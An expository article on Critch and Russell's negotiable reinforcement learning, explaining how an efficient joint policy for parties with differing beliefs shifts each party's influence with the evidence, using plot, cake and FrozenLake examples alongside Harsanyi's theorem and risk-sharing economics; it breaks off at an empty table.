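# Influence as a bargaining resource in agreements between parties with different beliefs

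## Joint decisions between parties who disagree about the facts

People who own or run something together often have to adopt a single plan. They can bargain over influence, meaning the weight each party's interests get when the group chooses what to do. They can fix that weight permanently or let it depend on what they later observe. The second option gives people with different beliefs something to trade, since each can accept less weight in circumstances they think unlikely in return for more weight in the circumstances they expect.

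The subject draws on bargaining theory, social choice theory (the study of how a group can turn many people's preferences into one decision) and the theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Its central result comes from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which describes what an efficient plan must look like when the people it serves disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a shorter version. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had in mind a machine that acts for two owners, such as a couple's household robot or an AI system that two states share. Very little in the mathematics depends on the machine, and they point out that a corporation could take its place. A party can be a person, a firm, a state or an artificial agent.

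### One plot, two partners

Ines and Karl own a plot on which they can put up one building. Ines wants a guesthouse and Karl wants a workshop, but both find an architect's design for a mixed building tolerable. They have to sign a contract before a drilling test next month shows whether the ground is firm or wet. The builder charges the same either way, so the result would not change what either of them wants to build. Ines puts the chance of firm ground at 80%, and Karl puts it at 30%.

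Those percentages are the partners' prior beliefs, meaning the probabilities they hold at the time of agreement. A utility is a number for how much a party wants an outcome. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows how to derive utilities from a person's attitude to gambles. Ines's scale runs from 0 for the workshop to 10 for the guesthouse. If she is indifferent between getting the mixed building for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the guesthouse and a 40% chance of the workshop, her utility for the mixed building is 6. Karl's utilities are 10 for the workshop, 6 for the mixed building and 0 for the guesthouse. A party's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

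The contract need not name one building. It can contain a policy, a complete rule, fixed in advance, for what to do after each possible observation. With three buildings and two test results there are nine such rules. Five of them are enough to show what is going on:

| Policy | Ines expects (firm: 80%) | Karl expects (firm: 30%) | What they would expect if both put firm at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
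| Guesthouse either way | 10 | 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Guesthouse if firm, mixed if wet | 9.2 | 4.2 | 8 and 3 |
| Mixed building either way | 6 | 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Guesthouse if firm, workshop if wet | 8 | 7 | 5 and 5 |
| Workshop either way | 0 | 10 | 0 and 10 |

A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. In Critch and Russell's work, each party judges policies by its own beliefs at the time of agreement. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), the conference version of the work, calls this the *ex-ante* standard. By that standard the mixed building is a poor contract, because both partners expect more from the guesthouse-or-workshop rule. Ines expects 8 instead of 6, and Karl expects 7 instead of 6. If they agreed on the odds about the ground, whatever those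 odds were, they could not both prefer the rule, because their expectations from it would add up to exactly 10, against 12 for the mixed building. So the improvement exists only because they disagree, and at least one of them is too hopeful. Critch is aware of this, and said in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that he does not put the result forward as the way people ought to decide.

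If Ines and Karl fail to agree, they sell the plot. Suppose Ines values a sale at 4 and Karl values it at 3. This pair of numbers is the disagreement point, and negotiators call each party's own number its BATNA, for "best alternative to negotiated agreement". The disagreement point rules out some Pareto optimal policies. For example, choosing the guesthouse either way is Pareto optimal, but Karl would rather sell. Critch makes the same point about two nations, neither of which would agree to a machine that serves only the other. Pareto optimality is therefore far from enough to determine what the parties should sign.

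Critch gave Filan a practical reason for caring about it anyway. Negotiators seldom know how good the other side's alternative is, and a plan that could be better for both sides may needlessly be worse for one of them than their alternative. Suppose a buyer raises the offer, so that Ines now values a sale at 7. She will reject the mixed building, although both partners would have preferred the guesthouse-or-workshop rule to a sale.

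### Influence and control

Instead of naming buildings, the partners could give whoever acts for them a target to make as large as possible:

$$w_1 V_1(\pi) + w_2 V_2(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $V_1(\pi)$ is the utility Ines expects from it by her own beliefs, and $V_2(\pi)$ is the utility Karl expects by his. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are zero or more and add up to 1. A party's influence is its weight in this sum, and its starting weight is its influence at the moment of agreement, before anyone has observed anything. In Critch and Russell's model, the sum makes sense as long as the parties have the same possible actions, the same possible observations and the same number of time steps. They may even disagree about what states the world can be in.

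Control is a party's power to bring about or block a decision itself, for instance by a vote or a veto. A party can have either control or influence without the other. When an honest trustee manages a child's money, the child has all the influence and the trustee has all the control. Critch's wording does not always distinguish the two (he imagines a party who might "concede some control over the machine" by accepting a lower weight), but they are separate in his model. The parties choose a policy together, the machine carries it out, and after that nobody can object or shut it down. Critch and Russell leave the case in which the parties keep some active control to future work. This is a large omission because real partners nearly always keep some control, and a partner disappointed by the test result will be tempted to use it.

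### Harsanyi's theorem

The weighted sum goes back to the economist John Harsanyi and his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Many economists had by then stopped adding people's utilities together, because nobody could say how to measure one person's against another's. Harsanyi derived the sum from premises that look much weaker. As Karni and Weymark state them, the preferences of every individual and of society satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and a Pareto condition connects them. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of that condition, a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Together, Harsanyi's premises imply that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

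Critch and Russell derive the result for a group choosing a policy. If the parties share the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, at every step and after every observation, it maximises the expected value of one fixed weighted sum $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$, where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the parties' utilities. Critch told Filan that he had once expected there to be many sensible ways of combining preferences, but that many he had thought different turned out to be weighted sums. He also observed that Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared beliefs without saying so, since it treats everyone as having access to the facts.

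The reason behind the theorem is geometrical, and a sketch on paper is nearly enough to see it. Suppose that Ines and Karl both put firm ground at 50%. Plot each policy as a point, with Ines's expected utility running across and Karl's running up. The guesthouse is at (10, 0), the mixed building at (6, 6), the workshop at (0, 10). Now let the partners toss a weighted coin before anything else happens and follow one policy or another for good, depending on how it lands. A fair coin between the guesthouse and the mixed building gives Ines 8 and Karl 3, which is halfway between the two points. By changing the odds of the coin they can reach every point on the straight line between any two policies, so the achievable points fill a solid shape with no dents in it. Mathematicians call such a shape convex. (The guesthouse-or-workshop rule lands at (5, 5), on the lower left side of the shape, where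 the mixed building beats it for both partners. For people who agree on the odds, a drilling test is just another coin.)

A Pareto optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of the shape. Because the edge has no dents, a ruler can rest against it at that point with the whole shape on one side. The tilt of the ruler gives a pair of weights. Every point along the ruler has the same weighted sum, and any point with a higher sum lies beyond the ruler, where nothing is achievable. At (6, 6), a ruler with equal weights works because the mixed building scores 6 and the other two buildings score 5 each. Any weight for Ines from 0.4 to 0.6 also works. Above 0.6 the guesthouse scores highest, and below 0.4 the workshop does. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are tipping points, the weights at which the best joint decision changes.

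At a weight of exactly 0.6, the guesthouse, the mixed building and every random choice between them score 6, so the weights no longer determine a plan. Karl can get 3 from a sale, so he would accept a random choice only if the guesthouse had at most a 50% chance, but the weighted sum doesn't reflect this limit. Critch lists this among the problems that a usable negotiation framework still has to solve.

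The theorem also has a small gap when one party's weight is zero. If Karl has no weight, two guesthouses that Ines likes equally are tied even if Karl detests one of them. In that case, only the other is Pareto optimal in the sense defined above. Critch's first paper avoids this problem with a weaker definition, under which a policy fails only if some other policy is strictly better for both parties. Critch and Russell use the stricter definition, so their version needs either positive weights for both parties or a rule for breaking ties.

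The ruler argument doesn't require the partners to agree about the ground, as long as they agree about the coin. If we plot Ines's expectations using her 80% and Karl's using his 30%, the argument still holds, but the shape is larger and now has a corner at (8, 7). So at the time of signing, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the partners' expected utilities, whatever they believe about the ground. Partners who share beliefs can also merge their aims into a single utility function and keep maximising it with the same weights after the test, but when their beliefs differ, the weights have to change with the evidence.

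The weights mean nothing until the parties have fixed their utility scales. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the endpoints of a scale are arbitrary. Karl could measure his utilities from 0 to 100 without changing his preferences, including those over gambles. But equal weights would now give 5 for the guesthouse, 33 for the mixed building and 50 for the workshop, so Karl would get his workshop just by changing units. To undo the effect, the partners would have to set the weights at 10/11 for Ines and 1/11 for Karl. They could even build the weights into the scales and use an unweighted sum. So a contract that gives Ines "60% of the influence" is incomplete unless it also states the scales. One convention is to run each scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 10 for the best, but this is not obviously fair, since it gives a party who hardly cares the same range as a party who cares a great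 deal. How to choose starting weights is a question for drafting the agreement.

### Why talking may not close the gap

An obvious reply is that Ines and Karl should stop bargaining and talk about the ground. A famous theorem supports this reply. As Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia summarise it in *Change My View*, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if people have a common prior, and their present opinions are common knowledge, those opinions must be identical. A common prior means that they would have assigned the same probabilities before either had seen any evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Roughly, the other person's refusal to budge is evidence. If Karl has heard Ines's 80% and still holds to 30%, he has presumably seen something that she has not, and she should revise her estimate.

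Filan suggested to Critch that this work implies two people who can talk and still disagree are being irrational. Critch answered that real people come nowhere near meeting either condition. He said that a person's prior, on any reasonable reading, dates from before they had met many other people, and that people differ in their genes, culture and schooling. Filan objected that a prior need not be so fixed, because people learn new ways of reasoning and might argue their way towards a shared prior. Critch agreed that they can, but said that doing so changes which ideal reasoner a person resembles, and that Aumann's theorem does not cover such a change.

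A more ordinary reason common knowledge fails is that people stop talking before they fully understand their disagreement. For example, two people arguing about whether AI systems should respect people's privacy might spend hours narrowing their disagreement to a prediction about whether people without privacy will end up distressed, then stop without checking that they mean the same thing by "distressed". In Critch's experience, talking longer always reveals some confusion or difference in information behind a disagreement that had looked final. This seems right, and it implies that some parties who think they are basing their trade on a difference of opinion are basing it on a misunderstanding.

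Sharing evidence does not reliably help either. Suppose Ines and Karl both started at 50%, then found an old letter in which a surveyor called the ground firm. Ines thinks this surveyor was right 80% of the time. Karl thinks the seller was paying him and that he was right 30% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, takes her to 80% and him to 30%. Both updated correctly on the same letter, and they now disagree. Freeborn and colleagues see the same pattern in polls about the 2018 Senate hearing of Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh. Before the hearing, 42% of the public were unsure whom to believe. Days afterwards, 22% were unsure, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Partisanship alone could also explain those figures, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for it.

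Critch and Russell drop the assumption of a common prior but keep that of common knowledge. In their model, each party knows what the other believes at the time of agreement, has taken it into account, and does not wish to revise its own beliefs further. They call this assumption critical, though Critch told Filan that people rarely meet it. The assumption matters when one party has evidence the other lacks. If Karl has dug a hole on the plot and Ines has not, his 30% is information, and she would do better to learn what he found than to sign a contract that bets against it. Critch suggests that she might even give up some of her weight in exchange. The theory applies after such exchanges are over, when Ines is still at 80%, Karl is still at 30%, and each knows the other's estimate.

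## How influence must move with the evidence

Parties who still disagree after discussion can do better than any fixed division of influence allows. Critch shows this with a robot that is about to come across a cake. It can give the whole cake to Alice, the whole cake to Bob, or half to each. Alice and Bob each value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and neither cares about the colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and they have to instruct the robot before anyone has seen the cake.

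If they tell the robot to cut the cake in half, each gets 20. They could also tell it to give everything to Alice if the cake is red and everything to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob puts the chance of green at 90%, so he expects 27 too. Both prefer this to an even split, although one of them will get nothing. As with Ines and Karl, both expect to do better only because they disagree about the color.

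The colour doesn't affect what anyone wants, but it now matters to the robot. Critch and Russell compare this to a bet on trivia. Two people who would never base a decision on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 may still bet $100 on it, and the friend who holds the money then needs to know the year. In Critch's first paper, Alice and Bob disagree about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors, while in Critch and Russell's they disagree about the cake itself. The numbers are the same in both papers because the robot can only act on what it registers.

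### Why no fixed weights will do

Suppose Alice and Bob instead give the robot a fixed weight $r$ for Alice and $1-r$ for Bob. The robot looks at the cake and picks the division with the highest weighted sum. Giving Alice the whole cake scores $30r$, giving it to Bob scores $30(1-r)$, and cutting it in half scores 20 at any weight. These scores are the same whether the cake is red or green, so the colour can affect the robot's choice only when two divisions tie.

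| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits it or gives Bob the whole cake (a tie) | At most 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits it or gives Alice the whole cake (a tie) | 20 to 30 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

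When a fixed weight produces a tie, the robot can use the colour to break it. At a weight of exactly 1/3, it could split a red cake and give Bob a green one, so that Alice would expect 18 and Bob 29. This plan is Pareto optimal, so a fixed weight can yield a Pareto optimal plan if ties are broken in the right way. But at that weight Alice never gets more than half a cake, so the most she can expect is 20. (The printed proof mistakenly places this maximum at the policy that always gives Bob the whole cake, instead of the policy that always splits it.) Every fixed weight leaves at least one of them expecting 20 or less, while the bet gives each of them an expected 27.

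This is consistent with the fact that every Pareto optimal policy, including the bet, maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, because those weights apply before the robot sees the cake. If the robot uses equal weights at that point to compare whole policies, it chooses the bet, which scores 27, over the even split, which scores 20. If it looks first and then applies equal weights to the three divisions, it cuts the cake in half. So to carry out the plan that the parties would choose beforehand, the robot has to use different weights after it sees the cake.

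### The theorem

For a single observation, a line of algebra is enough to find those weights. A party's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations. Each term is the probability the party gives to the observation, multiplied by the utility it expects once the observation has come in. The weighted sum is therefore

$$w_1V_1(\pi)+w_2V_2(\pi)=\sum_o\Big(w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,\pi(o)]+w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,\pi(o)]\Big)$$

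Here $P_1(o)$ is the probability Alice assigned to the observation $o$, and $E_1[U_1\mid o,\pi(o)]$ is the utility she expects after it, given the action $\pi(o)$ that the policy prescribes. The robot's action on a red cake affects only the bracket for red, so the robot can maximize each bracket separately. In the red bracket, Alice's utility is multiplied by $w_1 \times 0.9$ and Bob's by $w_2 \times 0.1$. If they started with equal weights, the robot should now give Alice's utility nine times the weight of Bob's. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3.

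Critch and Russell prove the same thing for a machine that observes and acts many times. They start from the ruler argument, which they call the polytope lemma. A polytope is a shape with flat sides and corners. With finitely many actions, observations and time steps, there are finitely many policies without randomness, and the achievable pairs of expected utilities fill a polytope whose corners all come from these policies. The cake example has nine policies without randomness. Five of them are corners on the upper right edge, at (30, 0), (29, 18), (27, 27), (18, 29) and (0, 30), with Alice's expected utility first. Every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities for some pair of weights.

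Suppose someone tosses a coin before the machine starts, and it picks Alice with probability $w_1$ and Bob with probability $w_2$. The world then works as the chosen person believes, and the machine's score is that person's utility. The machine doesn't observe how the coin landed, so its expected score is $w_1V_1(\pi)+w_2V_2(\pi)$, which is the sum it was supposed to maximise. The problem of serving two people who disagree is therefore equivalent to the problem of a single agent, with one set of beliefs and one utility function, that doesn't know which of two worlds it is in.

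Formally, each party's view of the situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of acting step by step when the true state of the world is partly hidden. The coin toss combines two POMDPs into a third. (Both 2017 papers also multiply the probabilities of the observations by the coin's probability when they define this third process. That has to be a mistake, since the probabilities would no longer add up to 1, and the proof doesn't need it.)

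Once there is only one agent, the usual tools apply. The mathematician Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s that one can find the best plan by working backwards. For every possible record of what has happened, choose the best last action. Then choose the best action before it, taking the last one as settled, and continue to the beginning. At each point the agent acts on what it expects given the record so far, which means averaging over the two sides of the coin. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each side after the record, and this probability is proportional to the coin's original probability times the probability that the corresponding party gave to the observations. The result is that after a record $h$, made up of observations $o$ and earlier actions $a'$, a Pareto optimal policy chooses an action $a$ that maximises

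$$w_1\,P_1(o\mid do(a'))\,E_1[U_1\mid h,a]\;+\;w_2\,P_2(o\mid do(a'))\,E_2[U_2\mid h,a]$$

The "do" means that $P_1$ is the probability Alice gave to these observations if the machine were to take these actions. The actions themselves don't change either party's weight, because both parties know the policy and so agree on how likely the machine was to choose them. The expectations assume that the machine will continue to follow the policy. With more than two parties, the expression has one term for each party, and the proof is essentially the same.

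The weights after the observations should add up to 1 again, so party $i$ now has

$$w_i(o)=\frac{w_i\,P_i(o)}{w_1P_1(o)+w_2P_2(o)}$$

A party's influence after the observations is proportional to its starting weight times the probability it gave to those observations. The machine must also judge each party's gain by that party's own beliefs. Critch told Filan (2020) that he considers this linear algebra rather than a deep fact, and that the only special thing about it is that somebody bothered to think about it. He guessed that nobody had done so earlier because few people had studied both sequences of decisions and differences of belief.

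Ines and Karl's plot works the same way. Ines gave firm ground 80% and Karl gave it 30%. If they start with equal weights, a firm result raises her weight to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73, and a wet result lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.22. These weights fall on either side of the tipping points, 0.4 and 0.6, so Ines and Karl should build the guesthouse if the ground is firm and the workshop if it is wet. Both of them preferred this rule to the mixed building. Any starting weight for Ines between 0.36 and 0.7 leads to the same rule, and no starting weight leads to the mixed building after both results.

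The requirement to use each party's own beliefs makes no difference in either example, because nothing relevant is uncertain once the test result or the colour is known. But suppose a guesthouse needs a licence, and the council will decide whether to grant it only after the building is finished. A guesthouse without a licence is worth 0 to Ines. She puts the chance of a licence at 90%, and Karl puts it at 20%. Whoever acts for the partners must use her estimate and count the guesthouse as 9 for her. After a firm result her weight is 0.73, so the guesthouse scores about 6.5 and beats the mixed building, which scores 6.

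Averaging the two estimates of the licence would no longer maximise the sum that the partners agreed on, because Ines bargained for her weight on the basis of what she herself expected from the contract. The average is 55%, so Karl's doubts would reduce the guesthouse's value for Ines to 5.5 and its score to only 4, and the partners would put up the mixed building.

When the parties give the same probability to every observation, the factors $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ cancel and the weights never change. If they also share all their other beliefs, the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum. If Ines and Karl agreed about the ground and disagreed only about the licence, their weights would stay the same after the test, but the sum would still have to use each person's own odds for that person's gains.

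### A run of observations

With several observations, the factors multiply. Suppose a drilling company sinks six boreholes, one a week, before the partners have to build. Ines thinks each hole has an 80% chance of being firm, whatever the others turn out to be, and Karl thinks each has a 30% chance. A firm hole multiplies the ratio of Ines's weight to Karl's by 8/3, and a wet hole multiplies it by 2/7. The last column of the table gives the building they should choose if they have to stop at that point.

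| Hole | Result | Ines's weight divided by Karl's | Ines's weight | Best building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drilling | | 1.00 | 0.50 | Mixed |
| 1 | Firm | 2.67 | 0.73 | Guesthouse |
| 2 | Wet | 0.76 | 0.43 | Mixed |
| 3 | Firm | 2.03 | 0.67 | Guesthouse |
| 4 | Wet | 0.58 | 0.37 | Workshop |
| 5 | Firm | 1.55 | 0.61 | Guesthouse |
| 6 | Firm | 4.13 | 0.80 | Guesthouse |

Multiplying everything at the end gives the same answer. Ines gave this run of results a probability of about 0.0164, which is 4.13 times Karl's probability of about 0.0040. Because both treat the holes as independent, the order of the results doesn't affect the final weights.

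Ines loses more influence from a wet hole than she gains from a firm one, because she was more confident that a hole would be firm than Karl was that it would be wet. Her gains and losses balance when about 56% of holes are firm. Near that share, both partners are badly wrong about the ground, and neither gains on the other over time. The rule compares the parties only with each other, so a poor forecaster gains influence whenever the other party forecasts worse.

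If Ines is right, Karl's influence soon becomes negligible. After ten holes, eight of them firm, her weight is about 209 times his, which leaves him less than 0.5% of the total. Critch described this to Filan as a little bet that the machine settles at every time step, so the weight of someone with very inaccurate beliefs goes "down and down and down".

A party's influence doesn't have to fall so far, though, because the party can learn from the results. The probability that Karl gives to a whole run of results is the product of his successive forecasts, and he makes each forecast knowing the earlier results. The Karl in the table never changes his forecast. Suppose instead that, before the drilling starts, he thinks Ines's 80% and his own 30% are equally likely to be the right figure for every hole. The probability he gives to any run of results is then at least half of what Ines gives it.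 If they start with equal weights, her weight can never be more than twice his, so he keeps at least a third of the influence even if a thousand holes in a row are firm. In general, a party that takes the other's view seriously from the start limits how much influence it can lose. However, this Karl also gains less than the stubborn one if the holes keep coming up wet.

### A bet, or a made-up fact

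Critch gives two explanations for why the weights move. The more natural one is that the policy settles bets between the parties. In his example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. While they are still bargaining, it makes sense for Alice to ask for more weight on her values if the Horsemen come and to offer Bob more weight if they don't. If they start with equal weights, her influence would be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, after an apocalypse and 11% after an ordinary day. Changing the machine's priorities in this way amounts to a bet, and a policy is Pareto optimal only if the parties have already made every such bet that both would like to take.

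The parties don't have to state their bet explicitly. A contract that reads "guesthouse if firm, workshop if wet" contains the bet without mentioning odds or weights, and Ines and Karl could sign it without having heard of the theorem. Critch also stresses that he did not assume the shift in weight. Parties who refuse it pass up an agreement that each of them, judging by their own beliefs at the time of signing, would consider better.

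Economists know a similar connection between weights and trades. In QuantEcon's lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a planner who weights each person's interests appropriately arrives at the same allocation of consumption goods as a competitive market in which selfish people trade. This supports the betting interpretation for goods that people can trade in any quantity. It is less clear that the interpretation carries over to a single building.

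Abram Demski, who writes about decision theory, also likes the betting interpretation. In *Complete Class* (2018) he calls the result, half in jest, "Critch's Futarchy theorem", after the economist Robin Hanson's proposed system of government in which people vote on values and bet on beliefs. Someone who bets badly under Hanson's system loses money but keeps an equal vote on the government's goals. In Critch's model the parties bet what Demski calls their voting stake, instead of money. Demski considers this more extreme than Hanson's system and probably too harsh for a government, but he thinks Critch's analysis shows how to improve on Hanson's version.

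Critch's other interpretation treats the imaginary coin as real. The side it landed on, $B$, is a hidden fact that determines both how the world works and whose utility function is the correct one to pursue. Either cakes tend to be red and Alice ought to have them, or cakes tend to be green and Bob ought to have them. The starting weights are the machine's initial beliefs about $B$, and a red cake is evidence both that Alice is right about the world and that she should get the cake.

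Critch calls this a bit unnatural. He made up $B$ for the proof, and people often consider it an error to mix questions of fact with questions of value this way. But he notes that many people feel they can find answers to moral questions by observing the world. If somebody's mind worked roughly like a Pareto optimal compromise between several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, then a shift of weight between the outlooks might feel to that person like discovering a moral truth. This is speculation, and he gives no evidence that anybody's mind works like that.

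Updating influence uses the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating, multiplying a starting number by the probability of what happened and then rescaling so that the total is 1. Critch says that the resemblance is algebraic and that the meaning is quite different. Ines's beliefs about the ground measure how likely she thinks various possibilities are. Her influence was initially set by negotiation and doesn't measure how likely anything is, so nobody involved needs to believe that she has a 50% chance of being right about what the plot is for. She and Karl each apply Bayes' rule to their own beliefs and don't change their utilities.

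The weights also can't be probabilities of anything real, such as the chance that the ground is firm, because the right weights depend on the scales on which the partners measure their utilities. But a firm result multiplies the ratio of the weights by 8/3 on any scale, because that factor depends only on the partners' forecasts.

Demski's derivation in *Complete Class* helps explain why the same arithmetic turns up in both places. It begins with a theorem about one person choosing under uncertainty. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. If there are finitely many states and actions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The proof is the ruler argument again, except that the axes now show how well a rule does in each state, and the tilt of the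 ruler gives the probabilities. If the axes represent people instead of states, the tilt gives Harsanyi's weights. If those people also make different forecasts, the weights change by Bayes' rule as the observations come in. Demski calls the parallel between a group's weights and one person's probabilities an amusing mathematical pun, and adds that a shared derivation doesn't make the two the same thing.

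### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built a small program in 2018 to see the theorem at work. They used FrozenLake, a simulated grid from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for learning programs. An agent moves north, south, east or west and gets a reward when it reaches a goal. The first party wants the agent to reach a goal labelled 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second party wants it to reach a goal labelled 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that a move fails with probability 0.2 and the agent lands on an unintended neighbouring square. The agent can always see where it is, but it doesn't know which party's version of the lake it is on, and it treats the parties' weights as its beliefs about that. The researchers computed its policy in advance with a standard approximate method, using 331 sample points to cover the beliefs it might hold.

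In the first test, the agent was on a lake where every move succeeds. It started towards goal 2 in the top right corner, which was the goal of the second party, the one that was wrong about the ice. The first party had given each move a probability of 1 of succeeding and the second had given it 0.8, so each success was slightly better evidence for the first party and increased its weight. By the ninth frame the agent had made eight successful moves, and it turned down towards goal 1. Eight successes multiply the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by $1/0.8^8$, which is about 6. If the parties had started out equal, the first would now have 86% of the influence. The weights changed with every move, but the agent changed direction only when they crossed a threshold.

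They then ran the same policy on slippery ice, where the first move failed. The first party had given this failure a probability of zero, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The experiment's most useful lesson for anyone about to sign such an agreement is probably that a party claiming certainty can lose all its influence in one step, rather than gradually as a merely confident party would.

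The researchers also wanted to know when the losing party would notice that it was losing, because a party that sees its prospects collapse may be tempted to stop cooperating. At each point along the two routes, they ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey under the losing party's own beliefs and averaged the rewards. On the firm ice, the second party expected a good chance of reaching goal 2 until the ninth frame, when its expectations dropped sharply. On the slippery ice, the first party could tell after one move that the agent would never go to goal 1. The second party's late surprise is a little worrying because its influence had been shrinking since the first move, and someone who watched only where the agent was heading would have seen no sign of it.

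These runs illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because an agent that plans correctly for the combined problem has to behave in roughly this way. They mainly showed that an approximate planner can do so on a small grid. The parties were two sets of assumptions in a program, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept such an agreement, or keep to it once they had lost. In December 2020 Critch told Filan that individual researchers from various groups had taken an interest in the work, but that no whole lab had taken it up and there had been no rush of follow-up work. He thought that people find it hard to stay motivated on a problem when nobody around them is obsessed with it.

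## How influence differs from money

After a firm test result, Ines has more influence and Karl has less, much as if he had paid her. But money, unlike influence alone, lets the partners choose a building first and settle afterwards who gains from it, and bet on the ground without letting the bet determine what they build.

### What side payments do

Suppose Ines and Karl can pay each other, and each values €1,000 at one point of utility, however much money they already have. Economists call this transferable utility, where the parties can pay each other in something, usually money, that each values at a constant rate. A payment then lowers one partner's utility by as many points as it raises the other's, so it changes their shares of the total but not the total.

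The mixed building gives the partners 12 points in total, the guesthouse and the workshop give 10 each, and a sale gives 7. If the partners can pay each other, they should choose the mixed building, because they could switch to it from any other plan and compensate whoever lost by the switch. They then have to divide the 5 points they gain over a sale. An even split gives Ines 6.5 points and Karl 5.5, which requires Karl to pay her €500. Harder bargaining by either partner would change only the payment.

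Without payments, a party who wants a better deal has to ask for a different plan. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, describe a couple who could play tennis in the Bahamas or go shopping in Paris. Each would rather stay at home than go on the other's holiday, however short, but they might still agree to toss a coin to choose between the trips. If they kept separate bank accounts, one could also pay the other to come along.

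Money helps even more when the partners disagree about the facts. Without money, Ines expects 8 and Karl expects 7 from the guesthouse-or-workshop rule. With it, they can put up the mixed building whatever the test shows, and agree that Karl will pay Ines €6,000 if the ground is firm and she will pay him €6,000 if it is wet. The winner ends up with 12 and the loser with nothing. Ines expects 9.6 from this contract and Karl expects 8.4, so both prefer it. The building is also worth 12 points in total instead of 10. Partners who can bet only with influence have to settle the bet through what they build, which can be wasteful.

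Ines and Karl would like to bet more, because each further €1,000 at even odds adds 0.6 to what Ines expects and 0.4 to what Karl expects. Only their savings limit the bet. This is a sign that the assumption of a constant rate doesn't hold for large bets. Demski points out in *Weird Things About Money* that the standard arguments for valuing money at a constant rate tend to assume a person can go into debt without limit. He adds that someone for whom extra money matters less and less will still value small sums at a nearly constant rate. Transferable utility is therefore a fair approximation for a €500 payment between two property owners, but a poor one for a bet that could ruin either of them.

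Utility is not always transferable, even when parties share nothing except money. Lemaire's *Exchange de risques entre assureurs et theorie des jeux* treats a market of insurance companies that pass risks to one another as a game with non-transferable utility. A company close to ruin needs an extra franc more than a rich one does, so a payment between them can change their total utility.

Influence also differs from money because nobody spends it. In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* (2021), Demski compares influence to an exchange rate or a price, and money to a thing that people exchange. When Ines and Karl have equal influence, whoever acts for them will take a point from Karl only if that gives Ines more than one. After a firm result, when her influence is 0.73 and his is 0.27, it is worth taking up to 2.67 points from Karl to give her one. Building the guesthouse doesn't use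 up her influence, so if the partners have to choose a roof the next day and have learned nothing new, she still has 0.73. But she can't use it to buy something outside the partnership, as she could with €6,000.

### Sharing a pot of money

Economists had worked out how to share money under uncertainty long before Critch's theorem. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, Borch (1962) asked how insurers should exchange risks. He concluded that they would not in general reach a Pareto optimal result if each responded to a market price for risk, and that they would have to negotiate. Robert Wilson's *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) analyzes groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the proceeds, including groups whose members disagree about the probabilities.

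Their rule for an efficient division fits on one line. In every state of the world $s$ in which both parties receive something,

$$w_1\,P_1(s)\,u_1'(x_1(s)) = w_2\,P_2(s)\,u_2'(x_2(s))$$

The starting weights and probabilities enter as they do in Critch's theorem. Party $i$ receives $x_i(s)$ euros in state $s$, and its marginal utility, $u_i'$, is the extra utility from one more euro. If the left side were larger in some state, the parties could raise their weighted sum by moving a euro from the second party to the first in that state, and if the right side were larger, by moving one from the first to the second.

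Suppose Alice and Bob, who disagreed about the colour of the cake, have €100 to share instead. Alice still thinks red is 90% likely, Bob thinks it is 10% likely, and they have equal starting weights. The efficient division depends on their relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra euro loses value as a person gets richer. If it is 1, doubling someone's money halves the value of their next euro, and if it is 2, doubling their money cuts that value to a quarter.

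| Utility of $x$ euros | Relative risk aversion | Party that was right gets | Party that was wrong gets | Sure sum each would accept instead of the bet | Influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
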